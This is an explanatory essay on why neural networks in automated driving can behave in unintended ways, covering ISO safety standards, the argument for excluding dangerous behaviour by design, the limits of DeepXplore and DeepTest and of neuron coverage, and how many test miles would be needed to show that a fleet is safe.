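# Unintended neural-network behaviour in automated driving, and the case for excluding it by design

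## How a neural network's error becomes a hazard on the road

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, brakes and accelerates a road vehicle for part or all of a journey. Its developers usually rely on deep neural networks ("networks" for short), which are many-layered functions whose numerical parameters are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Networks find pedestrians, lane markings and traffic signs in camera images, and increasingly they also choose the path. A network can overlook a pedestrian even when every sensor, chip and line of code works as intended. Unintended behaviour is an output or manoeuvre that the developers did not want, from a system in which no part is broken. The dispute is over whether a good test record is enough before such a vehicle drives among people, or whether developers need a design in which the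 dangerous behaviour cannot occur.

The importance of the answer depends on the degree of automation, which SAE International, the engineering society whose terms the car industry uses, grades by level. At level 2, the car steers and keeps its distance while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over on request. At level 4, the system has to reach a safe state without help.

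No present system drives everywhere. Developers define an operational design domain (ODD) for each system, the conditions of road, weather, speed and time in which they designed it to drive. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, give an example for a path planner on German motorways: asphalt or concrete, no pedestrians or bicycles, air temperature between −20 and +50 °C, wind below force 8, speeds up to 130 km/h, and other vehicles that all drive forward. They point out that the last condition may not hold, since vehicles may reverse on a motorway, for instance in a jam or during a police operation, and that the planner may then find no feasible path.

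### Behaviour that comes out of training

Most perception networks learn from labelled recordings. A label gives the right answer: this patch of the image is a person, that one is road. The network computes its own answer, a formula called the loss function turns the difference between the two into a number, and an algorithm shifts the parameters a little in the direction that makes the number smaller. Then come the next recordings, and so on until the number hardly falls any more. Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues (2022), in *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, describe training as a mathematical optimisation problem, and in its simplest form it fits on one line:

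minimise over θ:  L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is one of N recordings, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ; θ) is the output of a network with parameters θ, and ℓ is the loss function. The developers choose the recordings, the loss function and the architecture (the form of f), and the network's behaviour is a by-product of these choices.

The average in that formula counts every example equally, as four Bosch engineers, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024). A safety engineer instead weighs a mistake by how often it occurs and how severe its consequences are. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If p is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, whether the network has mistaken a bus for a truck or a person for empty road. Developers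 can give dangerous mistakes more weight or add more recordings of dangerous cases. Both help, but extra data for one case can change performance on others.

A reviewer can find the line in a conventional program that handles stop signs and check whether it is right, but a neural network has no such line. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) notes that a network may have hundreds of millions of parameters and concludes that source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing, both standard practice for safety-critical car software, do not apply to it. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 2024, includes the same point in its definition of an AI model, which generates predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". *What's Really Different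 with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) quotes and adopts this wording.

Abrecht and colleagues warn that two networks can perform equally well by their loss functions and still have completely different weaknesses, none of them obvious. *DeepTest* (2017), an early work on automated testing of self-driving software, likens repairing a network to patching a bug, with developers adding the inputs that caused the error to the training data or altering the network. Unlike a patch, which changes only the lines the programmer edits, retraining can change any of the network's parameters.

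### From the sensor to the brakes

A computer's wrong output can hurt people only if a machine acts on it. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a paper from eleven carmakers, suppliers and technology firms, divides driving into a sequence of steps: determine the vehicle's location, perceive the relevant objects nearby, predict what they will do, plan a collision-free and lawful path, and execute it.

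In Conrad and Schildbach's architecture, the planner receives a new list of objects every 50 milliseconds, with each object's class, position, speed and predicted movement over the next six seconds. The planner uses this list to compute a trajectory, a controller turns the trajectory into commands, and the drivetrain, brakes and steering carry them out. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 1.8 metres between lists and about 217 metres in six seconds.

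The planner's requirements allow it to treat all of this input as current and fully correct. This is reasonable because another team develops the perception modules, but an object missing from the list is then missing from every later step. No prediction covers it, the planner may lay the path through its position, and the controller then follows that path accurately. An object missing from a single list seldom matters, because the next list arrives almost at once and tracking software can bridge the gap. Misses that persist over many frames are dangerous, as are detections that flicker on and off, because the flickering confuses the tracker.

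An end-to-end driving network replaces most of the chain with a single trained function from sensor data to a path, or even to steering and pedal commands. Developers commonly train it on recordings of human driving or with rewards in simulation. Using fewer modules has an engineering advantage because interfaces are a common source of safety problems, as Conrad and Schildbach remark about conventional planners. But it also removes the object list, which engineers could use to compare the software's description of the street with the street itself. If an end-to-end car does not slow down for a stop sign, it may be hard to tell whether the network missed the sign or detected it but still produced the wrong path. Some designs keep intermediate outputs for that reason.

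The safety literature on perception needs further work before it can be applied to networks that plan the vehicle's path. Abrecht and colleagues confine their analysis to perception and note that end-to-end systems involve additional learning methods and challenges. Wäschle and colleagues doubt that a conventional algorithm could easily monitor a learned path planner, because there are too many ways to plan a path.

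### Two kinds of failure, two standards

ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a short circuit in a control unit or a software fault. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a fault-free component that leads to a wrong output in particular circumstances. It can lie in the specification, as when the specification for a motorway pilot omits an uncommon road sign, or in a component's performance, as when a radar's range is too short. The standard defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by these insufficiencies. According to ISO, an acceptable level of safety requires developers to address both malfunctions and insufficiencies.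 In October 2025, ISO marked the 2022 text for revision.

The distinction matters in practice because the classic remedy for a malfunction, running two identical computers side by side, does little against an insufficiency. A hardware fault in one computer is exposed when their outputs differ, but two copies of the same network given the same image will make the same mistake and agree. Some of the detailed requirements in ISO 26262 also fit neural networks badly. Wäschle and colleagues report an earlier analysis by Salay and others, which found that machine learning could satisfy a large part of the standard but left five gaps. The gaps include that a training set is incomplete by definition, that a black-box network cannot be broken down into smaller, checkable parts as the standard demands, and that some of the prescribed techniques make sense only for programs in conventional languages.

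### The missed stop sign

ISO 21448 contains a cause-and-effect model that Abrecht and colleagues illustrate with a car at an intersection. The model starts with a triggering condition, a circumstance in the world or the sensor data. In their example, this is an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead a network, which someone has placed in the scene. The patch activates a functional insufficiency that has been in the network since training without visible effect. This weakness comes from the network's brittleness: its output can change greatly when the input changes in ways that do not affect the input's meaning. The detector then fails to report the stop sign, a wrong output that the standard terms an "output insufficiency". This leads to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, which drives on without stopping even though none of its parts has broken.

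A hostile patch is a slightly awkward example, since the ISO standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The model also applies without an attacker, because changes in light, weather and sensor noise can set off the same brittleness. It applies to weaknesses outside neural networks too. Conrad and Schildbach run the same steps with a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The weakness has no effect on a straight road, but on a curve with a slower car ahead, the radar detects that car late, the system brakes late, and the two cars collide.

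None of these steps necessarily leads to the next. Abrecht and colleagues also consider a road sign that requires a stop but never appeared in the training data. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also requires a stop, the output is wrong but the car still stops. Other components can also prevent a hazard or contribute to one. According to the ISO text reproduced in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025), an output insufficiency can act alone or in combination with those of other elements. A map that lists the stop sign might supply what the camera missed, but if the map is also out of date, the two weaknesses together produce the hazard.

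Engineers can also use the model to design tests, but only for triggering conditions that somebody has thought of. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how engineers combine a triggering condition with a driving situation and set pass or fail criteria for the vehicle's response.

To find the rest, Abrecht and colleagues examine what causes insufficiencies in a network. They name fourteen such causes, which they call "safety concerns", and sort them into four groups by source.

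| Group | Concerns | An example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-world context | The ODD defies full specification; data cover it incompletely; the world changes over time | Electric scooters appear, and a detector without training data on them will generally classify their riders as pedestrians |
| Data and data set preparation | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; biases; mismatch between recorded and real conditions | Almost identical frames from one video end up in both the training set and the test set, so the test score is unreliable |
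| Characteristics of the network | Side effects of design choices; unreliable confidence values; brittleness; incomprehensibility | A guitar pasted over the picture of a monkey turns the detected class into "person" |
| Analysis and evaluation | Gaps between intention, specification and result; metrics that ignore safety; unknown answers in rare cases | A test set full of large, unobstructed objects gives a misleading average |

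Only the two middle groups are specific to deep learning. The open world and the limits of evaluation affect any component of an automated vehicle, learned or hand-written. Nolte and colleagues attribute a large part of the trouble with established verification processes to the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation, rather than to machine learning. In their example, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. If the specification never mentioned hidden areas where a person might stand, the car will pass too fast, whether a network or a set of rules drives it.

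They are right about that case, and it limits what can be blamed on networks, but networks still add a problem. If a rule-based planner ignores hidden pedestrians, an engineer who thinks to check can see this in the rules. For a network, Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that slight variations in the input can change the output significantly, and that the inner workings are in practice a black box for the engineer.

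### The argument for exclusion by design

From these pieces one can build the case for a stricter demand than good test results:

1. Unintended behaviour of a network in a vehicle can kill people.
2. Developers cannot test all the inputs that the vehicle may receive.
3. A failure can lie right beside correct answers, so a passed test says little about the inputs around it.
4. Therefore developers must exclude the behaviour by design.

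The premises appear separately, in works with different aims. Hardly anyone disputes the first, and *DeepTest* already listed real accidents involving automated cars in 2017. It also supports the second premise, noting that the space of possible inputs is extremely large. A colour image of one million pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has 256 to the power of three million possible values, a number with more than seven million digits. Nearly all of those images are noise that no camera will ever record, but there are still far too many realistic ones for any test programme to cover.

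The chief evidence for the third premise is adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), a survey of the past decade, reports that such changes can lead to false predictions even when a person can't perceive them. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines the phenomenon as a mismatch between a person's decision and a network's. Such a mismatch need not involve an attacker, despite the word "adversarial".

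The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. Someone could accept all three and still argue that testing every input is unnecessary, because a sample of ordinary driving gives an estimate of how often failures occur, and the vehicle may drive if they are rare enough. Answering this objection requires a further premise. It could be the ethical premise that developers may not expose people to a lethal behaviour they could have ruled out, however rare it is, or the practical premise that no feasible amount of testing can show that failures are rare enough. The argument also depends on exclusion being possible, which is a question for engineers and mathematicians.

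Exclusion by design means building the network, or the system around it, so that a specified class of behaviour cannot occur or cannot reach the controls. For example, in *Neural Networks for Safety‐Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues propose a method for designing a highway motion predictor that is guaranteed not to suggest a move into the right lane while another vehicle is on the right. The guarantee covers only that manoeuvre and one step of the processing chain. If that step depends on an object list from which perception has dropped the other vehicle, the cars can collide even though the guarantee holds.

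People who call for safety by design may mean one of two things. In the strong version, developers must exclude the dangerous behaviour altogether, and a low measured failure rate is no substitute. In the weak version, testing is necessary but not sufficient, so developers must also provide evidence about the design, including why they chose the training data and loss function and what happens when the network is wrong. Abrecht and colleagues ask for this kind of justification for every choice in building a network, because tests may not reveal all the harmful side effects.

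Industry and official documents lean towards the weak version. Wood and colleagues combine safety by design with verification and testing, and they aim for a "positive risk balance" compared with the average human driver, which allows for some accidents. In a policy brief, the JRC, the European Commission's in-house research service, says it is key to address the safety of AI in automated driving by design, but it also calls for vehicle tests that take the specifics of AI into account. ISO's criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk, which allows some risk to remain.

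The strong claim, that design can exclude all unintended behaviour, is hard to sustain in an open world. Nolte and colleagues maintain that uncertainty about what a vehicle will encounter can never fall to zero, so some residual risk always remains, whatever the technology. A defender of exclusion can accept this and claim only to exclude a specified class of behaviour under specified conditions. A proof or a safety mechanism could in principle meet this weaker claim. Its value on the road then depends on how much of the danger falls within the specified class and on whether the conditions hold when the car is moving.

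## Why a finite set of tests cannot cover what a network may do

The idea that developers cannot test every input is older than automated driving. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform almost none of them in its lifetime, but all of them had to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones it would perform.

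Dijkstra concluded that engineers who treat the multiplier as a black box can test only a sample of its multiplications and may miss whole classes of critical ones. He proposed arguing from its internal structure that it works correctly. For programmers, this meant writing programs whose structure makes such an argument possible.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* qualifies the remark in its title. It points out that a developer can prove a function correct by trying every input, if there are few enough, and that a passed test proves the absence of a bug for the input tested. This holds for networks too, since a network with fixed parameters normally gives the same answer to the same image. But a camera on a moving car practically never records the same image twice, so a test is useful only for what it shows about other images.

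### From one passed test to the next input

In ordinary software, one test can show how the program handles many other inputs. Suppose a program contains the rule "if the rain sensor reads above 5, drive at most 80 km/h". A tester who reads the rule finds two cases, tries a typical value from each, and tries the values on either side of the boundary. These four tests can cover every reading because the program runs the same instructions for all readings on one side of the boundary. Testers call such a group of inputs an equivalence class.

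Coverage criteria help testers find cases they have overlooked. A tool records which lines and branches of the program the tests have executed, and reports any branch that no test has entered. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), an early work on testing neural networks, gives the example of a program that misbehaves only for the input 0xdeadbeef, one of about 4.3 billion possible values. Random tests will almost certainly miss it, but a reviewer can see in the source code that the program checks for this value, and a coverage tool will flag the branch that follows the check.

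A network's program code has no separate branch to inspect for each kind of object. Every image passes through the same multiplications and additions, and the network distinguishes a pedestrian from a lamp post through its parameters. Pei and colleagues executed every line of code in each of 15 networks by running ten randomly chosen inputs through it.

Many networks contain something like equivalence classes. A neuron, the network's basic computing unit, adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function. In the common ReLU type, the neuron outputs zero if the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. The whole network computes a single linear function for all images that switch on the same neurons. But 1,560 such neurons, the number in two of the small driving networks that Pei and colleagues tested, allow up to 2^1560 on-off patterns, or about 10^470. Even among images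 that share a pattern, the answer can change from "pedestrian" to "road". A passed test therefore does not justify assuming that similar images are safe, and adversarial examples show that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can change the answer.

### Counting the inputs

For a colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the earlier count of possible images rises to 256^6,220,800, or about 10 to the power of 15 million. Nearly all of these images are noise, so the count overstates what testers would need to cover.

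A more reasonable count is based on scenes instead of pixels. Suppose a test engineer describes each scene by 20 factors, such as rain, height of the sun, road surface and the pedestrian's clothing, and allows five values for each. This gives 5^20 scenes, or about 9.5 × 10^13. At a million simulations a day, running them all would take about 260,000 years. Five values per factor is also coarse, since a single value for clothing might have to cover every dark coat.

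Pairwise testing drastically reduces this number by requiring only that every combination of values for any two factors occur in at least one test. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, each with 25 combinations, for a total of 4,750 combinations to cover. Each test covers 190 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary. A known mathematical construction covers them all in 45 tests, which the simulator above would finish in about four seconds.

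The method rests on the assumption that failures need no more than two factors to coincide, and it leaves most combinations of three untested. The 20 factors give 142,500 such combinations, and 45 tests can include at most 51,300 of them, or 36%. Pei and colleagues describe a crash in which three factors did coincide. A Tesla on autopilot hit a trailer that the system had failed to recognise because it was white, stood against a bright sky and rode high above the road. A pairwise test set could include each pair of these factors without including all three together.

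Testers can require combinations of three or more factors instead. Covering every combination of five factors takes at least 3,125 tests, and a simulator could run many times that number in a day. Combinatorial explosion is therefore a weaker objection than the figure of 260,000 years suggests. The harder problem is that someone has to list the factors, and a network may react to something not on the list.

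### The missing specification

A test also needs a right answer to compare the output with. For a program that sorts numbers, a few lines of code can check that the output contains the same numbers in ascending order. The equivalent check for pedestrians would be a rule over six million pixel values that holds exactly when the image shows a person. Nobody can write that rule, which is largely why the car needs a network. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the testing tool DeepTest, consider it infeasible to write a specification for driving as a whole by hand, because it would have to recreate the logic of a human driver. They add that there is usually no single correct steering angle for an image.

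Developers use labelled images in place of a specification. They train the network on most of the images and test it on the rest. The test score is how often the network agrees with the labellers on the test images. It indicates how the network will perform on the road only to the extent that those images represent what the network will encounter there.

Test images may be so close to training images that a network can score well from memory, a problem called test-set leakage. Driving data are prone to this even when developers keep each video in one set, because recording cars often pass along the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined networks that draw a map of the road from sensor data while the car is moving. The creators of the standard datasets had separated training and test data by time rather than by place, because they wanted to evaluate the detection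 of moving objects. In one dataset, about 80% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples lay within five metres of a training sample, so a network could do well by recognising the street. The effect is probably smaller for pedestrian detection, because the people change between drives even if the buildings do not. Developers can avoid this form of leakage by testing in districts where they recorded no training data.

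Rare events cause a different problem. Pei and colleagues mention a second crash, in which a Google car wrongly predicted that a bus would give way, and they attribute both crashes to situations missing from the companies' test sets. To see why such gaps persist, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange situation on the road, and each occurs once in ten million kilometres. Each kind is too rare to matter much alone, but a car meets one of them every thousand kilometres on average. Engineers call this a long-tailed distribution. A fleet that records a million kilometres will encounter about 950 kinds, and a second million kilometres will add about 860 more, which leaves more than 80% of them still missing from the data.

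Even a clean and representative test set may fail to distinguish a good network from a bad one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the test set but behave differently in use. Suppose, for example, that most pedestrians in a dataset are on zebra crossings. One network may learn to respond to body shape, while another relies partly on the stripes. Both get the same score on test images from the same streets, but the second misses a person on an unmarked road. Tests on unmarked roads would reveal the difference, but someone would first have to suspect that a network might rely on the stripes.

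### DeepXplore and DeepTest

In 2017 two overlapping research groups tried to find such failures automatically, without people labelling every test image. Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore, which compares several networks trained for the same task. If their outputs for an image differ, at least one network is probably wrong.

The tool starts from an image that all the networks classify alike, as class c. It picks one network, j, at random and then alters the image in small steps so as to increase the following quantity:

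Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c for the image x. The first two terms favour images that network j no longer assigns to the original class but the other networks still do. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the aims. The tool calculates which change to the pixels increases the total fastest, and keeps adjusting the image in this way until the networks disagree. To keep the images plausible, it makes only certain changes, such as brightening or darkening the whole image, or adding small black spots that imitate dirt on the lens.

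For driving, the tool compared three variants of DAVE-2, a network design from the chipmaker Nvidia that computes a steering angle from a camera image. In separate runs with 2,000 starting images each, it produced 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 images on which the networks disagreed. Finding the first disagreement took about half a second on a laptop. In one case, a network correctly steered left at a guardrail, but when the image was made slightly darker, it steered right, into the guardrail.

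All three driving networks scored above 99.9% on the researchers' measure of accuracy, so the test scores hardly reflected these differences. Because the three designs differed slightly, an experiment with handwritten digits came closer to pure underspecification. Pei and colleagues compared networks of the same design whose training sets differed by only 100 images out of 60,000. The tool still found disagreements, after 616 steps on average. When the training sets differed by a single image, it found none within 1,000 steps.

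The method cannot find a mistake that all the networks share. DeepTest avoids the need for a second network by using a metamorphic relation, a rule about how two outputs should relate to each other. Fog, for instance, should not greatly change the angle at which a car steers along a given stretch of road. Tian and colleagues therefore altered recorded images with artificial fog, rain, blur, rotation and other effects, and counted an error whenever this condition failed:

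(θ̂ − θ_t)² ≤ λ · MSE

θ̂ is the human driver's steering angle, θ_t is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's average squared error on unaltered images. The factor λ sets the tolerance.

The researchers applied the tool to three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a competition run by the online school Udacity. With the tolerance λ set to 5, it reported 6,339 errors, of which they judged 130 to be false alarms after looking at the images. Fog accounted for 4,448 of the errors, and 4,112 of those came from a single network. The totals depend heavily on the tolerance. For rain, the tool reported 6,133 errors at λ = 1, 741 at λ = 5 and 63 at λ = 10. The results show that the networks had serious weaknesses, but the totals don't measure how unsafe the networks were.

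Tian and colleagues reduced one network's errors by retraining it with two thirds of a set of artificially foggy and rainy images. On the remaining third, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. It also fell slightly on unaltered images. However, the test images came from the same image-editing filters as the training images, so the result shows that retraining can reduce errors in this artificial fog, but the improvement may not carry over to real fog.

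### Neuron coverage

Both tools were also meant to help testers decide when to stop. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a measure of how much of a network the tests have exercised. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* describes it as a variant of statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have executed.

To compute it, a tester runs every test image through the network and records the output of every neuron, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within each layer. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one image. Neuron coverage is the share of covered neurons:

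NC(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (number of all neurons)

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with six neurons. Four of them count as covered at a threshold of 0 (67% coverage), but only one does at a threshold of 0.75 (17%). The tester chooses the threshold, and nothing in the network determines the right one.

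The original argument for neuron coverage was that it is much harder to satisfy than code coverage. Ten inputs that executed every line of code covered only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons in the driving networks, at a threshold of 0.75. DeepTest also assumed that a network behaves similarly for all inputs with similar neuron coverage, so that coverage could define the missing equivalence classes. The evidence for this was thin. DeepTest found a strong rank correlation of 0.78 between coverage and steering angle in one network, but correlations of −0.10 and −0.11 in the other two. Two images can also activate the same proportion of neurons without having any active neurons in common.

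High coverage also takes few inputs to reach, so it does not show that a driving network has been fully tested. Starting from 12 images, DeepXplore reached 100% coverage in all but the final, fully connected layers of the driving networks in about ten seconds. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs reached nearly full coverage, and its own tests still found failures after coverage had reached 100%.

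One limitation of neuron coverage is that it ignores which neurons are active together. Pei and colleagues imagine a network in which one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and which mistakes a clown's face for a car when both are active. They use the example to argue for higher coverage, but testing the network on an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without revealing the mistake.

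Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They extended two standard methods for generating adversarial examples so that they would also activate more neurons, and used them to generate 2,095 test sets containing over 200,000 images for eight networks, two of them for driving. They then calculated how coverage related to the number of defects a test set revealed (how often the altered images fooled the network), how realistic the images looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible outputs. They obtained 64 results for each of these three properties.

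| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Realism of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against generating tests to raise the measure, though they do not call it useless. They also point to earlier doubts about whether code coverage tracks defects in ordinary software, so the analogy with statement coverage may never have been a strong reason to rely on the measure.

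*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that tests with high coverage found so many failures in the first studies because of the search for adversarial inputs, which was aimed at finding failures anyway, rather than their coverage. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), is consistent with this. Tests designed to raise coverage found fewer defects than tests that followed the network's gradients towards a wrong answer.

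Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) later tried to fix the measure in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. They dropped the threshold and measured how widely the neurons' outputs vary across the test set and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this problem by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 100 if the ±10 pair comes first and 62.5 if the ±5 pair does. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

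Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage by the number of faults found, because a test set of only extreme cases may expose many faults and still leave most ordinary driving untested. This is a fair defence of the idea of coverage, and it weakens the case built on adversarial examples, but it doesn't establish what a developer can conclude from a high score. Coverage is harder to define for a network than for code, because code consists of separate units that a tool can tick off, while a neuron's output is continuous. Setting a threshold on that output creates units, but they are arbitrary, and without a threshold the score has no maximum, so the tester again does not know when to stop.

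### Tests in simulation

DeepXplore and DeepTest check single outputs on recorded images, so a wrong steering angle never changes the car's path. DeepTest also covers only steering, because the networks it tested did not control the brakes. In a simulator, the steering angle does change the car's path, and a small error can grow into a collision or disappear in the next second.

Engineers can also use a simulator to search for dangerous situations. They describe a scenario with numbers, such as the pedestrian's starting point and walking speed, the car's speed and the amount of light. The simulator runs the scenario and returns a score, for instance the smallest distance between car and pedestrian. The search program keeps the scenarios with the smallest distances, varies them a little and runs them again, so it spends most of its time on scenarios close to a collision. Tian and colleagues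 describe an earlier project that searched this way for critical situations in a system that warns drivers of pedestrians, including pedestrians in the dark. They note that the project depended on scenarios experts had selected by hand. Like pairwise testing, the search can vary only the factors that somebody thought to include.

Generative models can add realism. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe DeepRoad, a tool that uses a generative network to redraw a road image as the same road in rain or snow. It exposed errors that simpler image filters had not, although it did not explore the possible inputs systematically. More recent generative models can produce video of entire drives, but they learn from recordings and so have the least data on events that are rare in those recordings.

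Differences between simulation and the road can mislead developers in two ways. A network may fail on an artificial image that no real camera would produce, leading developers to spend effort on a harmless weakness. More dangerously, it may pass in simulation and fail in real rain. Tian and colleagues admit that their rain and fog may not be exactly reproducible in reality, where the effects also depend on the position of the sun and the size of the raindrops. Even images that look right to people may not be adequate, because a brittle network can react to rendering details that no person would notice. Before relying on simulated results, developers need to reproduce real recordings in the simulator and check that the network responds to both versions in the same way.

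### The case for testing

A University of Washington course slide calls Dijkstra's observation "accurate, but largely immaterial", because testing is meant to build confidence, even in safety-critical applications. The retraining results partly support this view. Testing found thousands of errors in the Udacity networks, and retraining reduced the error in artificial fog and rain by more than 40%.

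There are too many possible scenes to test them all, but a tester can still estimate how often a network fails by sampling. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 scenes at random from those the vehicle will actually meet, has people label them, and finds that the network fails on 20. The estimated failure rate is 0.2%, with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. The margin would be the same whether there were a trillion possible scenes or 10 to the power of 15 million, just as an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The developer also does not need to define a pedestrian in pixels, as long as people can recognise one.

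But such an estimate is valid only if the test scenes are a fair sample of those on the road. Leakage and changes in traffic after the recordings both violate this condition. Tests that search for failures violate it by design, so DeepXplore's 1,930 disagreements from 2,000 images do not imply a 96% failure rate on the road. A developer therefore needs targeted tests to find weaknesses and random tests to estimate how frequent they are. After retraining, the developer has to measure again, because the earlier estimate applies only to the old network.

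Random samples also become uninformative when failures are very rare. If a network fails dangerously in one scene out of ten million, 99.9% of random samples of 10,000 scenes will contain no such failure. The network will then get a perfect score, as would one that fails a hundred times less often. Telling the two apart takes far more driving than any test set contains.

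## How many miles would show that a system is safe, and what fleets have shown

In 2013, 32,719 people died in road crashes in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a single car driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would be involved in a death about once every 420 years. A car ten times as dangerous would still average about 42 years between deaths, so a few years without a death would not show which car was safer. Developers therefore test whole fleets and add up the miles.

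### The failure-free test

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a failure, and the developer wants to claim that its failure rate is below r per mile. If the true rate were r, the chance of getting through one mile without a failure would be 1 − r, and the chance of getting through all n miles would be

P(no failure) = (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

For any rate above r, the chance would be smaller still. If e^(−rn) is 5%, then either the rate is below r or the fleet has had luck of a kind that comes at most once in twenty such tests. Statisticians express this by saying that the rate is below r with 95% confidence. For any other confidence level C, the developer sets e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solves for n:

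n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the required distance is 3 divided by the rate. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this gives 275 million miles.

The figure became well known in 2016 through *Driving to Safety*, a paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They calculated that 100 test cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. The requirement would fall to 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for individual components, and rise to 422 million at 99%.

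Vehicles safer than the average human driver often fail this test. A vehicle exactly as deadly as the average human driver has a 5% chance of passing, as intended, but one twice as safe has only a 22% chance, and even one ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time. A vehicle can still be shown to be safe after a death, but one death raises the total distance needed to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 580 million.

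The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. All three are doubtful for a real fleet.

### Injuries and crashes are easier to count

A real fleet will have failures, so Kalra and Paddock asked two further questions. The first was how far a fleet must drive to estimate its failure rate to within 20%. At 95% confidence, the relative uncertainty of a count of x events is about 1.96/√x. This falls to 20% at 96 deaths, which a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would reach after 8.8 billion miles.

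The other question was how far it must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate, the distance is

n = λ · ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ))²

Here z₁ = 1.645 allows at most a 5% risk of declaring a fleet safer when it is as dangerous as human drivers, and z₂ = 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting that a safer fleet is safer. If the fleet's fatality rate is 20% below the human rate, n is about 11 billion miles, and the fleet would be involved in about 99 deaths over that distance. If the improvement is only 5%, n rises to 215 billion miles.

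Kalra and Paddock's results for three kinds of event, with the time that 100 cars would need, show how much depends on what one counts:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No failure, rate at most the human one | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
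| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

They concluded that test driving before a vehicle goes on sale cannot by itself establish its safety with respect to deaths. Their numbers are somewhat low because the researchers treated the human rate as exactly known, but drivers do not report every crash, and the death rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved.

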